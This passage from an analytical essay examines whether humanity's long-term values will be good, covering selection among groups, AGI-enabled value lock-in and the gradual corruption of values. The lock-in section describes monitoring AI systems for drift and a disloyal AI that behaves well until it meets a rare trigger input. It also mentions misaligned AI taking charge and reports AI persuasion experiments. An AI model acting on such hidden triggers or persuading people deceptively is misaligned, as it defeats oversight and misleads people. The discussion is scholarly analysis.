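Crawford's main objection to the second premise is that fanatics care about the long-term future too. Nazis, religious extremists and ethnic supremacists have all had plans for the world that reached far beyond their own lifetimes. He models their spread with the replicator equation, which comes from evolutionary game theory:

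d*x*/d*t* = *x*(*f* − *f̄*)

Here *x* is a group's share of the population, *f* is its growth rate and *f̄* is the average growth rate across all groups, weighted by share. A group's share rises whenever it grows faster than average. The patient savers follow the same equation. At first their share rises by 0.01 × (3 − 2.01) percentage points a year, or about a hundredth of a point. When they own half, it rises by 0.5 × (3 − 2.5), or a quarter of a point.

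The equation represents a group's values only through its growth rate. One of Crawford's models starts with a population in which 1 per cent share Christiano's outlook and grow at a rate of 1.5, 0.2 per cent are fanatics who grow at 1.8, and the rest are short-sighted people who grow at 1. The share held by Christiano's allies rises to just over 20 per cent and then declines, while the fanatics' share keeps rising. Before the decline, Christiano's allies would have had good reason to think they were winning.

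These growth rates are invented, and Crawford admits that no fanatical movement is likely to outgrow everyone else forever. Fanaticism does well in times of fear and often collapses afterwards. In another of his models, ten fanatical groups take turns growing very fast and shrink in between. A smaller group that grows steadily ends up outnumbering them, even though some fanatical group is always growing faster. Which group ends up larger therefore depends on long-run growth rates, which nobody knows. Influence also depends on more than size. Tolerant people may gain it because they reason better and compromise more readily, and fanatics because they are willing to seize power and silence their opponents.

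Against the first premise, Crawford argues that people who care about the distant future have more reason to hesitate, because they know how much is at stake, how little they can predict and how likely they are to be wrong about values. Someone with short-term aims may reshape institutions without worrying about any of this. His example is Donald Trump's withdrawal of the United States from the Paris climate agreement, which could have had long-lasting effects even if Trump wasn't thinking about the long term. This shows that short-sighted people can change the future, but not that they will steer it towards what they want or keep their wealth and power for their successors, which is what selection rewards. The objection is more serious if a single reckless act could end the competition before patient people have had their 470 years.

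As for the third premise, far-sighted people with good values could still fail. They might build AI systems that don't share their aims, give those systems aims that they themselves would reject on reflection, or end up in a war with aliens. Crawford adds that there are many more ways for the future to go badly than to go well, so he doesn't expect the fanatics' mistakes to cancel out everyone else's. He concludes that it is deeply uncertain whether the future will be good.

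### What selection tracks

People who care about present problems find it harder to save, so they lose influence to people who care only about the future. Suppose altruists and fanatics each own 1 per cent of the world's wealth, and both would grow at 3 per cent a year if they saved as much as they could. The fanatics do so, but the altruists can't bear to ignore people who are suffering today. They spend an extra 1 per cent of their wealth on them each year and grow at 2 per cent, like the rest of the world. After about 470 years the fanatics own half of the world's wealth, and the altruists' share has fallen to 0.5 per cent.

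The altruists haven't necessarily made a mistake. They have relieved suffering for nearly five centuries, and they are more than ten thousand times richer than when they began. Their smaller share hurts them only where more for one group means less for another, as with territory, political power or galaxies. They can keep what they have and spend it as they like if defence is strong, but otherwise the fanatics may take it.

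Copying the fanatics' thrift would close this gap, but Carlsmith lists other advantages that are harder to copy. A rival may be willing to lie or to use methods that cause suffering, and it may have no frail biological humans to protect. It may also not care whether its successors share its values, so it can expand and modify itself without spending resources on checks. This last advantage directly threatens Christiano's argument, because his patient altruists succeed only if their heirs and AI systems stay loyal to the original purpose.

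Selection does put some pressure on beliefs about how the world works, because a power that is wrong about rockets will lose to one that is right. The optimists' comparison between moral truth and flight runs into difficulty here, because a badly shaped wing harms the animal that has it, while a moral mistake often harms somebody else. The owners of the contented digital servants lose nothing by denying them rights, and might become less competitive if they granted them. Railton's mechanism for moral progress depends on discontent, so it doesn't protect workers designed never to feel any.

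Some good traits do help their holders compete. Trust makes trade cheaper, curiosity leads to inventions, and Assadi notes that evolutionary processes produced a large part of today's world, which still contains much that is good. But selection preserves such traits only as far as they give a competitive advantage. Assadi suggests that digital minds might evolve to be better workers by taking more joy in their work, or by being more afraid of doing it badly. If both made them equally productive, competition would give employers no reason to prefer the joyful workers.

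Patient altruists could fail for the same reason. They plan to save now and spend on what they value once they are safe. But a group that for centuries promotes whoever is best at accumulating resources may come to want accumulation for its own sake. If that happens, nobody in charge will want to spend anything once the group is safe.

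## The case that values will be fixed too early

The patient altruists risk losing their purpose while they wait, because their values may shift with each generation of heirs, staff and AI systems. A group that could stop its values from shifting would escape that risk, but the same ability would let a dictator preserve his values, or a society preserve its failure to recognise the interests of digital minds. Some philosophers think that advanced AI will make this possible, perhaps within decades. If they are right, whoever holds power at that time could decide which values guide the far future, before the moral inquiry that optimists rely on has made much progress.

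### What counts as lock-in

*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) makes the most detailed case. The authors define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can do every relevant task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. They think civilisation could settle into any of many stable forms, and that early events will decide which. They contrast this with several other views. One is that Darwinian pressure will push intelligent life towards maximal reproduction, and another is that moral reflection will lead it to some higher goal. If either is right, the outcome is more or less settled already. A third view is that nobody will ever be able to predict what intelligent beings will do over the next thousand years.

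On their definition, a feature of civilisation is locked in at a particular time if how it will turn out in the long run is notably uncertain before then and much less uncertain afterwards. Global value lock-in applies this to values. Beforehand, powerful actors might end up adopting many different values. Afterwards, they all hold values from a much smaller set, and it is very unlikely that any of them will ever adopt others. A lock-in that eventually ends can still count if it lasts at least millions of years and makes a substantial difference to how good the future is.

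Ord defined lock-in as a state in which key aspects of civilisation's future are almost impossible to change, but this definition doesn't specify who is unable to change them. For example, AI guardians might be able to rewrite a constitution at any time but be designed never to want to, so change would be possible in one sense but would never happen. MacAskill makes a similar point in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) about rulers who could change their minds but never will. He adds that a society might keep changing within narrow limits, as in an endless cycle of boom and bust, or might pass a point that largely determines its future long before that future arrives. Whether the United States or China comes to dominate the world after the creation of superintelligence could be such a point, even if the winner's government later changed a great deal.

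MacAskill treats lock-in as a strong form of persistent path dependence, with no sharp line between the two. Path dependence is persistent when an outcome that could easily have been different lasts for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's future.

Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge that defining lock-in by uncertainty has a drawback. The definition covers both a ruler who rashly imposes his first guess about the good society and a thoughtful society that is still willing to change its mind but has reflected for so long that it is unlikely to. Even convergence on moral truth could qualify. The narrower worry about fixing values *too early* is that they might stop changing while they still contain mistakes that people would otherwise have found and corrected.

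### How an institution could keep its values

Suppose a world government runs the society with the digital servants and wants to keep its constitution forever, including the clause that makes digital beings property. Finnveden and colleagues argue that it could probably do so with AGI.

An institution with AGI that wanted to lock in its values would begin by storing a detailed specification of them. Written rules preserve little of the judgement behind them. Nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible about a moral dilemma created by a new technology, for example. The institution could instead store whole minds, such as emulations (software copies of particular human brains) or AI systems that had spent a long time discussing difficult cases with the founders. MacAskill compares this to a Supreme Court that could summon the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton and ask them what the US Constitution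 means. The values could be complex and of almost any kind, including democratic decision-making, a ban on certain weapons, reverence for a religion, or whatever some particular group would have wanted. A few values could not be locked in this way, such as those that condemn their own entrenchment.

Next, the government would need an institution that acts on the specification. Rulers have always depended on soldiers and officials with desires of their own. If AI systems did all the essential work, the government would no longer need people whose loyalty might waver. Developers could design these systems to pursue the intended goal single-mindedly, test them in many simulated crises, and perhaps read their intentions from their internal computations. The systems would also have a reason to protect the goal themselves. As *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) explains, an agent with almost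 any goal is more likely to achieve it if its future versions share that goal.

This step assumes that people can solve the alignment problem, which is to make AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend. Nobody had solved it when Finnveden and his co-authors wrote, and they accept that it could be very difficult, but they think lock-in requires solving only an easier version. The systems need only be about as capable as humans. They can be slow and expensive to align, because a dominant institution can ban cheaper rivals. Their values can also differ slightly from the founders' values. A founder might well choose one imperfect handover to an AI that never has to hand over again, rather than hundreds between human generations. Finnveden and his co-authors expect that if people fail to solve even this version, misaligned AI systems will end up in charge and ordinary human politics will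 not continue.

The government would then have to check its AI systems against the stored originals, because a system that learns can change its goals even when its hardware works perfectly. For an important decision, officials could start a fresh copy of an original mind, which has had no chance to drift, and tell it only what it needs to know. They could also brief several copies differently and let them argue. They could reset AI workers that do routine jobs to a tested state every day, and have other systems supervise any worker that needs long experience. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by MacAskill and Moorhouse, describes a simple version in which a regime takes a snapshot of a perfectly loyal model and keeps replacing its workforce with fresh copies.

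Testing might miss a disloyal system that behaves well until it receives an input its testers could not have produced, such as the factors of an enormous number, which are very hard to find but easy to recognise. Finnveden and colleagues suggest supervising a system whenever such an input appears, or looking inside it for signs that one would trigger disloyalty. If some arguments reliably destabilised the systems, a sufficiently conservative institution could keep those arguments away from them. In the extreme, it could end philosophical inquiry and technological progress.

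Finally, the government would have to prevent disruption. Natural disasters are a small threat to an institution that keeps everything it needs in many places. Ord put the existential risk from them at about 1 in 10,000 this century. The worst of them threaten humans mainly by filling the air with dust and killing crops, and AI systems don't need crops. The Sun will make Earth uninhabitable in a billion years or so, but an institution that had kept enough technology could move.

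Rebellion is harder to rule out, but a government with overwhelming military and economic power could watch everybody. In 2022, hardware that probably performs at least as many operations per second as a human brain rented for about $10 an hour. At that price, running one AI observer for every person, day and night, would have cost about $88,000 per person a year. The price of computing has historically fallen by a factor of 6 to 300 each decade, so by 2032 the cost might be between about $300 and $15,000. Finnveden and his co-authors doubt that a regime would need to watch everybody. It might be enough to stop people from building very destructive weapons and from leaving for unclaimed parts of space. They are less sure about hacking, since a highly centralised world might be unusually vulnerable to it.

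They find the arguments about storage and disruption solid, but are less certain about the alignment and stability of the AI systems, because they can't show that they have ruled out every source of drift. They are most confident about lock-in lasting millions of years on Earth, since a society that doesn't mind stagnating has little need to learn anything. Setting aside alien civilisations, they think a society could probably stay stable for a trillion years.

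They argue only that such an institution is feasible, not that anyone will build one, and they allow that most people might end up with similar ideas about what is good after long enough reflection. They also concede to moral realists that if serious philosophical inquiry leads very different minds to the same conclusions, institutions that keep inquiring could not lock in many different value systems. In that case, only institutions that refused to pursue certain questions could hold on to the wrong values.

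### Copies that fail together

Simple arithmetic shows why storage is the easy part. Suppose an institution keeps five copies of a file and compares them every day. At each check, every copy has a probability of 0.001 of having gone wrong since the day before, independently of the others. The institution accepts whatever most of the copies agree on and repairs the rest. It loses the original contents only if at least three copies go wrong between two checks. There are ten ways to pick three copies out of five, so the probability is about

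10 × 0.001³ = 10⁻⁸

or once in 100 million checks. That is about once in 270,000 years. With eleven copies, at least six have to go wrong together. There are 462 ways to pick six out of eleven, so the probability is about 462 × 0.001⁶, or 5 in 10¹⁶, and the institution can expect to wait about six trillion years. Six extra copies have made the file roughly twenty million times safer.

Now suppose that once in a million checks something spoils every copy at once. It might be a faulty software update, or a saboteur with access to all the sites. The institution will lose its file about once every 2,700 years, whether it keeps five copies, eleven or a thousand. Finnveden and colleagues recognise that the calculation depends on the copies failing independently. A meteor that hits a computer damages all of its data at once, so they would spread the copies across Earth and eventually across space,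 but distance doesn't protect against a flaw that all the copies share.

Shared flaws are more worrying when the institution combines judgements instead of comparing files. One of the safeguards in *AGI and Lock-in* is a majority vote among AI systems with slightly different backgrounds, which would cancel out any drift that was effectively random. But today's language models often make the same mistakes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts on 568 questions by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, from three different companies. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, while the usual figure among human forecasters is between 0.1 and 0.3. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of fifteen models was right 84.3 per cent of the time, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model. At least one of the fifteen was right on 98.4 per cent of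 the questions, but the models that were wrong tended to choose the same wrong answer and outvote it. Better models may not solve the problem, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more strongly correlated among the more accurate models, and among models from the same developer.

These were mistakes about law and future events, and nobody's values changed. An institution could also check its judges in ways other than a vote. But its judges would probably be copies or near-copies of one model, and much more alike than models from competing companies. An argument that persuaded one of them to abandon the founders' values might persuade most of them, and the majority would then approve the change.

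### Other ways for values to last

A common objection to trying to improve the long-term future is that the effects of anything people do now, short of preventing extinction, will eventually fade. MacAskill replies that civilisation could still settle into a lasting state after changing throughout recorded history, just as a roulette ball moves unpredictably before coming to rest in one slot. *Persistent Path-Dependence* argues that civilisation has kept changing because people die, can't choose the next generation's values, and can't build institutions that reliably represent them after their death. AI-run institutions would remove the last of these limits, and he describes technologies that could remove the others.

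Immortality is one way values could be fixed too early. If Stalin had been able to upload his mind in the 1950s, he could have lived indefinitely and filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. Medicine might also end biological ageing, so the people who hold power when AGI arrives could still hold it in the distant future.

People who chose to die could still pass on their values exactly, by designing their successors. MacAskill expects most new beings to be AI systems whose makers choose their preferences, and he thinks parents may one day be able to choose their children's preferences too. A dictator who could choose his subjects' preferences would not need secret police, because they would sincerely approve of him. A free society could also entrench its errors this way. The physicist Max Planck suggested that science advances as older scientists die and a new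 generation takes over. If moral progress works like that, it may depend on each generation growing up without too much pressure to share its parents' moral views. In that case, parents who designed their children to be good by the standards of the day would end moral progress.

People might also fix their own values. A religious zealot could make his faith immune to evidence, and a party loyalist could make her loyalty irrevocable to prove its depth. Ordinary people might face strong social pressure to adopt an unshakeable horror of whatever their community finds repugnant. Some of these changes would last because the person would have no motive to undo them, as when someone comes to want both to obey a certain teacher and to keep wanting to.

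Other developments would make plans less likely to fail. At technological maturity there would be no new inventions to upset the existing order. A concentration of power would remove rivals and critics. MacAskill accepts that a global dictator might reflect at length or give up power, but he thinks both are unlikely, because a dictator never has to justify his moral views to anyone, and because the people most likely to become dictators are unusually likely to be sadistic, narcissistic or psychopathic.

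Values could also last without a single ruler if star systems are much easier to defend than to conquer, because whoever settled a system first could keep it indefinitely. Under a "finders keepers" rule, the groups that were most powerful when settlement began would hold most of the universe's resources from then on. An auction would favour whoever was richest at the time. Settlement could happen surprisingly early. MacAskill estimates that a few minutes or hours of the Sun's total energy output would be enough to send small, very fast spacecraft to every star system in the Milky Way and to all the other galaxies within reach. Many value systems would then exist side by side, in proportions that depended on a brief early period.

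AI could make promises permanent too. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that two countries could set up an agreement that AI systems would enforce forever, even if both came to regret it. This would make peaceful bargains easier to reach, because neither side could break its promises, but it would leave no way to correct a bad bargain.

Values could become fixed without anyone intending it. Finnveden and colleagues think the world's values might stabilise by default once technology stopped changing, people stopped dying, and AI systems could pursue any goal equally well. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) describes another possibility, using a mathematical model in which institutions influence people, people influence AI systems, and AI systems influence institutions. In the model, each pass around this loop slows moral change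 a little more. The effect is worse when a few people have very many social connections, because their hardened views spread to everyone else. So far this is a result about a model, and it doesn't measure how strong the loop is in any actual society.

### From ten years to a million

A regime doesn't need all of these technologies from the start, so the point of no return could come long before the technology for permanent lock-in exists. MacAskill imagines a world government whose leaders can be confident of only ten years in power. They use that time to secure the next twenty years, then use those to secure the next forty, and so on. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity".

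If each term is twice as long as the one before, the government will have lasted more than a million years after seventeen terms. If it has a 5 per cent chance of falling in each term, its chance of surviving all seventeen is 0.95¹⁷, or about 42 per cent. If that 5 per cent risk also halves with each term, the government has about a 90 per cent chance of lasting indefinitely. Even the case with a constant risk per term assumes that the risk per year halves with every term, and past regimes have rarely, if ever, become safer at that rate. The argument works only if AI makes each period of security much better at producing the next one.

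Values could be entrenched in the same gradual way. A group might first secure its power and only later decide which laws to make permanent. MacAskill thinks the American founders may already have entrenched their values, if liberal values survive in the Constitution until the United States leads the world into the age of superintelligence and builds AI-run institutions based on those values.

Finnveden and colleagues note that almost any preference about the future gives its holder a reason to want lock-in, to stop the future from straying too far from that preference. AGI might also speed up technological and political change so much that leaders would need far more stability than they have now just to keep power, and perhaps to survive, for the rest of their natural lifespans. Once they had secured that stability, they might be able to extend it with little extra effort.

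Another argument is that even a small yearly chance of lock-in adds up over a long future. If civilisation has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of entering some permanently stable state, the chance that it will have done so is 63 per cent after a thousand years and 99.995 per cent after ten thousand. The yearly chance might fall towards zero, but if every stable state that now seems possible became permanently very unlikely, something about civilisation would already have stabilised.

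### How much this century could settle

MacAskill estimates that the expected variance in the value of the future will shrink by about a third this century. He thinks most of that reduction will come from events other than human extinction or AI disempowering humans. He bases the estimate on personal judgement rather than a model or data set.

A one-third reduction in the variance of the future's value is different from a one-in-three chance of lock-in. Suppose, as a simplification, that the future will be worth either 1 or 0, with equal probability. The variance is 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25. If the events of this century will move the probability of the good outcome to either 79 per cent or 21 per cent, the variance will then be 0.79 × 0.21, or about 0.17, which is a third less. In this example, most of the uncertainty remains in 2100, even though the odds have changed a great deal.

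The estimate depends partly on when AGI arrives. In August 2025 MacAskill cited forecasts from the site Metaculus of a 77 per cent chance that AGI, on one definition, would arrive by 2045 and a 90 per cent chance that it would arrive by 2100. If AGI arrives by 2045, more than half of the century will remain in which lock-in could begin.

AGI alone isn't enough for lock-in, since it might take much longer to make AI systems stable enough. MacAskill expects these steps to follow quickly because he thinks AI may start to accelerate its own development, which he calls an intelligence explosion. In Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, he puts the chance that one begins within ten years at over one in three. Growth would then be so fast that a country with a small lead might soon be far more powerful than all the others.

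Knowing that an effect will last helps people decide what to do only if they can also predict whether it will be good or bad. MacAskill includes this predictability in his definition of persistent path dependence, but it is harder to establish than persistence. Immortal rulers might preserve their prejudices forever, or they might gain wisdom that nobody acquires in an eighty-year life. MacAskill's case is stronger for dictatorship, where he can point to the kind of people who seek absolute power as a reason to expect bad outcomes.

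### Doubts about durability

Every regime that set out to last forever has so far fallen or changed. Nazi Germany, which Hitler said would last a thousand years, lasted twelve. Finnveden and colleagues attribute past instability to foreign intervention, the ageing and death of leaders, new technologies that favoured new values, and rebellion, and argue that AI could remove each of these causes. A world government would also remove a subtler foreign influence, the example set by other countries. The economist Bryan Caplan argues that Soviet party members lost faith in their system partly because people in freer countries were visibly richer and happier.

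The evidence is mixed on how much rulers' deaths matter. An analysis by Anders Sandberg suggests that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if nobody aged, which makes immortality look much less important than MacAskill's Stalin example implies. But Caplan thinks succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. Both could be right, since most dictators lose power for reasons other than aging, while a regime that survives its founder may change its ideology once he is gone. These are only the known causes of decay, however, and nobody claims that the list is complete. A regime that removed them all might still decay from some cause too slow to have appeared in governments that lasted only decades.

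Another doubt is that an AI may be unable to keep its values fixed while it learns. Human values seem to be spread across habits, intuitions and ways of thinking, and they shift as we learn. If AI minds are similar, a system that has to understand a changing world can't keep its goals in a separate file, as some writers imagine, and protect them while it updates everything else. Even an unchanged rule can come to mean something else. If a constitution reserves rights for human beings, it's unclear whether they extend to a woman who has replaced her brain, piece by piece, with software. The founders' stored minds could rule on her case, but they would first have to learn what she is, and that might change their view of the digital servants.

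Resetting the judges limits how far any one of them can drift, but it doesn't remove the need to learn. A regime can reduce that need by preventing novelty. If it is content to stay on Earth, it can probably tolerate the resulting stagnation for millions of years, but crossing the galaxy would require it to keep solving new problems, which exposes its values to more risk.

In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, Hanson (2022) argues that the argument in MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future* confuses two processes. In one, an immortal power with stable values takes over the world and forbids any deviation. In the other, nobody takes over, and competition in a stable universe gradually makes the fittest values the most common. The distinction matters because a takeover fixes whatever values the victor happened to have, while competition selects values by how well they spread.

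Hanson also denies that immortality produces either takeover or stable values. Bacteria were until recently thought immortal, and they compete constantly. Firms, cities and nations can outlive their members, yet their values often change a great deal. Software can be copied forever, but it still goes wrong as people modify it and the systems around it change. So MacAskill's argument requires a power that both keeps its values stable and conquers everyone else. Hanson thinks the only scenario in the book that comes close is a single AI improving itself explosively fast, which he has long been sceptical of.

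This is a strong reply to anyone who relies on immortality alone. It is weaker against Finnveden and his co-authors, who give separate arguments for stability and don't need AI smarter than people. Firms and nations change partly because new people join them, and no firm has been able to restore its founders from a backup to inspect their successors. Still, Hanson's examples are real organisations and software, while nobody has built the kind of institution that *AGI and Lock-in* describes. His doubts about a takeover also remain, because an internally stable institution may never become dominant.

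Schliesser (2022), in *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3*, objects to the idea that technology will narrow the range of values. MacAskill says that writing gave ideas influence for thousands of years and that AI could give them influence for millions. Schliesser answers that writing also produced a great many new ideas. A technology can serve competing ends, as weapons do, and whether a society stays diverse depends heavily on its institutions, which he thinks MacAskill neglects. He points to the Hundred Schools of Thought, an exceptionally creative time in Chinese philosophy that MacAskill uses as an example of a culture before its values become fixed. This was also the Warring States period, and many ideas could flourish because no single empire ruled all the states.

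Schliesser is right that nothing about AI makes everyone's values the same, but lock-in doesn't require uniform values. AIs that preserve whatever values they have could preserve different ones in different star systems. Uniformity comes from the concentration of power, which AI might or might not encourage.

Finnveden and his co-authors say that an institution could last for millions of years if a large majority of the world's economic and military powers agreed to set it up and gave it the means to defend itself. Schliesser also objects that this makes a utopian assumption of near world peace, at a time when climate change will be putting the great powers under growing stress. His objection lowers the probability of lock-in by agreement but doesn't show that it is infeasible. Conquest or a decisive lead in AI could also produce a dominant power without any agreement, although rivals who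 saw this coming would have strong reasons to resist.

If rivals remain, each might be stable internally and still lose to the others. A reader of Forethought's summary asked whether natural selection would resume among immortal powers with conflicting values. It could, wherever attack is easier than defence. Rivalry may also give a power reasons to change its own goals. *AGI Safety Literature Review* notes that although agents generally protect their goals, an agent might change them so that it always honours contracts, because others would then be more willing to deal with it. Strong defences or enforceable treaties would let the powers leave each other alone, and their values could then last together.

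Even a ruler of the whole Earth may eventually meet an alien civilisation. Hanson expects competition from expanding alien civilisations in roughly a billion years, and so denies that anyone could fix values forever. Finnveden and his co-authors also think that first contact is probably billions of years away, and they accept that it could end an otherwise stable regime. That would be little comfort to the digital servants, who could live under the wrong values for a billion years first. The delay might also have lasting effects on the universe as a whole, because a civilisation that had spent that time settling galaxies could be very hard to dislodge.

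## The case that values will be corrupted without anyone choosing it

Humanity's values could get worse over decades without anyone choosing it, and perhaps without anyone noticing. A government that stored its founders' minds could compare its present values with its original ones, but humanity has no such record.

Wei Dai (2019), in *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty*, argues that things could go wrong in this way even if AI systems do what people tell them to. Dai, a computer engineer known for his work on cryptography, thinks that a good long-term future requires right answers to many very hard philosophical questions. He lists five ways to get them. People could solve the problems before they build advanced AI. They could come to understand philosophical reasoning (the study of which Dai calls metaphilosophy) as well as mathematical reasoning, and program that understanding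 into the AI. AI systems could learn philosophy from humans, or consult simulated humans. Everyone could agree to halt technological progress before settling space, and think for thousands or millions of years. Or AI systems could be corrigible, meaning that they accept direction and correction from their users, and could protect the users who care about philosophy until they had worked out the answers.

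Dai expects something to go wrong on every one of these paths. A halt, for example, needs agreement between competitors who have strong reasons to carry on. Corrigible AI leaves the philosophy to people, so it works only if living among powerful AI systems doesn't corrupt those people's values. Dai's writing on what he calls "human safety problems" explains why it might.

Dai compares human values to an image classifier, which may do very well on photographs like those it learned from but fail on strange ones, or on a picture that someone has altered slightly to fool it. He sees no reason to expect human values to be more robust. People acquired them in a narrow range of circumstances, and their judgements may be close to random outside it. Unlike a classifier, people can reason explicitly and notice when an argument conflicts with their intuitions. They have used explicit reasoning to deal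 with many things their distant ancestors never met. But intuition and reasoning can also err in the same direction, as when someone argues herself into what she already wanted to believe.

### How values could go wrong

New technology could give people choices that their values don't cover. Suppose a woman can copy her mind, have the copy do an afternoon of dull work and then delete it. She has firm views about killing and no particular views about forgetting an afternoon, and deleting the copy resembles both. *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* describes philosophy as central to how people extend their concepts and practices to new contexts. Societies have often had generations to do that. If AI brought hundreds of such inventions within a decade, people would have to act before they had worked out how their values applied, and they might then adjust their values to fit what they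 were already doing.

A helpful AI could make this worse by searching for whatever its user likes best. Suppose the options' real worth and the user's errors in judging it vary by the same amount, and both follow bell curves. On average, error will then account for half of the top-rated option's apparent advantage. If unfamiliarity makes the errors three times as large, that share rises to nine-tenths. In this simple model, the top-rated option is still better than an average one, but the user will greatly overrate it. Dai suggests that such a search could find much stronger versions of today's addictive games and social media, even though the AI was sincerely trying to please its user.

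Other people could also use AI to change her values on purpose. Dai thinks the attacker has the advantage, because success is easy to measure. A company that sells digital servants can try thousands of messages and keep the ones that lead more people to approve of owning such servants. A defender has to separate manipulation from useful information, and nobody knows how to specify the difference. She could cut off all contact with the outside world, but then she would stop learning from other people. Dai adds that someone with simple, fixed goals has an edge over someone with complicated values and honest doubts, since simple goals are easier to promote and protect.

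Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested how persuasive current AI systems are in four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a human or an AI for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. A control group chatted about something non-political. In the first experiment, debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition moved people 8.3 points further than the control conversation did. AI systems moved people 4.6 points further than the debaters did. After practising with a coaching tool that showed them what the AI would have said in their place, the debaters still trailed the AI by 4.1 points.

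The AI lost its persuasive advantage over human debaters when the experimenters limited its replies to human speed and length. Its normal replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. People changed their views more when a persuader made more checkable claims, and false claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as true ones. People mostly couldn't tell which claims were false. The correlation between the share of a persuader's claims that were false and people's sense that the persuader had lied was only 0.05.

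The fourth experiment measured behaviour. People could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a professional fundraiser. The fundraisers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence over the control group, and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

These effects had mostly worn off when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations. The AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. Neither the AI nor the fundraisers still had a detectable effect on donations. So a single conversation has little lasting effect, though nobody yet knows what daily conversations over several years would do. The experiments also measured opinions about policies, which can change when a person comes to believe a new claim, true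 or false, even if her basic values stay the same. The results therefore don't show lasting change in basic values.

They do support Dai's point that persuasion is easy to measure and so easy to train for. The UK AI Security Institute, which supported the research, has a policy against sharing the transcripts, partly because records of which conversations persuaded people could help someone train a persuasive model. Dai writes in *Wei Dai's Shortform* that protecting people from AI persuasion may require solving metaphilosophy, which could take at least several decades.

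Bad ideas can also win without a persuader if they are catchy. Suppose that everyone who hears "they're happy, so leave them alone" about digital servants repeats it to an average of 1.3 new people, while everyone who hears a careful argument about consent repeats it to 1.1. In the twentieth round of repetition, about 190 people hear the slogan for each person who originally heard it, compared with about 7 for the argument. This process doesn't depend on which idea is true. An AI system that wrote many versions of every idea and kept the popular ones would speed it up, even if its developers only wanted people to enjoy reading.

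Careful reflection has a different weakness, because the arguments we have already accepted change how we judge new ones. Imagine a philosopher who spends centuries thinking about ethics with an AI's help. Early on she accepts that a being has no moral claim on us unless it objects to how we treat it. Later she learns that the makers of digital servants designed them never to object. That ought to trouble her, but the principle she has already accepted implies that it doesn't matter. If each step in her reflection carries a 0.1 per cent chance of a serious mistake that she never corrects, she has about a 37 per cent chance of getting through a thousand steps without one, and about a 1 in 22,000 chance of getting through ten thousand. These odds depend on her never correcting the mistakes. If she regularly compared notes with people who had reflected separately, more reflection might leave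 her with fewer errors.

AI systems could compound everybody's errors at once, because they learn from what people write and people then learn from what the systems write. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* modelled how this feedback loop could slow moral change. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) ask whether it could also make a whole population confidently wrong.

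In their model, one AI adviser and *N* − 1 people try to estimate an unknown number. Each person keeps taking noisy measurements. The AI combines everybody's estimates and reports the result back to them. Let λ₁ be the weight the AI gives to each person's stated confidence, and λ₂ the weight each person gives to the AI's. People treat the AI as an independent source, although its answer already contains their own opinions, so they count the same evidence twice. Each trip around the loop multiplies the recycled confidence by

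(*N* − 1)λ₁λ₂

If the number of people multiplied by both weights is 1 or less, everyone eventually reaches the truth, but above 1 they become certain of a wrong answer. A hundred people with both weights at 0.1 are at the threshold. With both weights at 0.11, the product is 1.21, and after twenty trips the earliest confidence has grown about 45-fold, so errors in the first few measurements outweigh whatever people learn later. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that real people probably give each source less weight in a larger group and can check facts for themselves.

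They also ran a simulation in which a hundred copies of GPT-4.1-Nano, a small language model, simulated people with opinions taken from real Reddit debates. The simulated people repeatedly consulted an "authority" that only summarised the group's existing opinions. On all four topics, including whether population decline would be good for future generations, opinions gathered near one extreme. Because the simulation used one small model for every person, the result may reflect that model more than human behaviour.

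To get evidence from actual users, Qiu and colleagues analysed 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT models through a public website over a year. They picked out concepts related to morality, politics or religion and measured how varied these were. If models that learn from users narrow what users think about, variety should begin to fall faster when a new version arrives. On the main measure, this happened at all three version changes they could test. But over the full year, variety fell among people using GPT-4 and rose among people using GPT-3.5, and when the researchers followed heavy users individually, only two of six measures showed a statistically significant effect. They call the evidence preliminary and don't know why the drops happened. Like the persuasion experiments, the study doesn't measure lasting change in basic values, since someone can raise fewer moral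 topics with a chatbot without valuing anything differently.

### Whether obedient AI could protect its users

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah was more hopeful in the discussion that followed *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty*. He was most optimistic about corrigible AI. Its overseers would worry about their values drifting, as many people already do, and could tell it to be careful. They and the AI could work out a theory of how values become corrupted, and the AI could hold back risky questions until the theory was ready. Shah thought deliberate manipulation was mainly a problem of incentives, which policy might change. He also asked why AI should make the danger special, since people could come across the same corrupting ideas by thinking on their own.

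Dai replied that AI companies compete for customers, so their products will tend to obey careless users as readily as careful ones. Giving the overseers more control than the users would avoid this, but it would hand a few people enormous power, which also corrupts. A corrigible AI in a fast-changing world also has to ask for guidance constantly, and it may be unable to identify which questions are dangerous to ask. It can't easily supply the missing theory of corruption either, because such a theory is philosophy, and developers have much stronger commercial reasons to make AI good at technology. Shah suspected that AI might narrow the gap between technology and philosophy. He thought humans are only just capable of philosophy, so there may be more room to improve on them there, though he called this intuition fragile.

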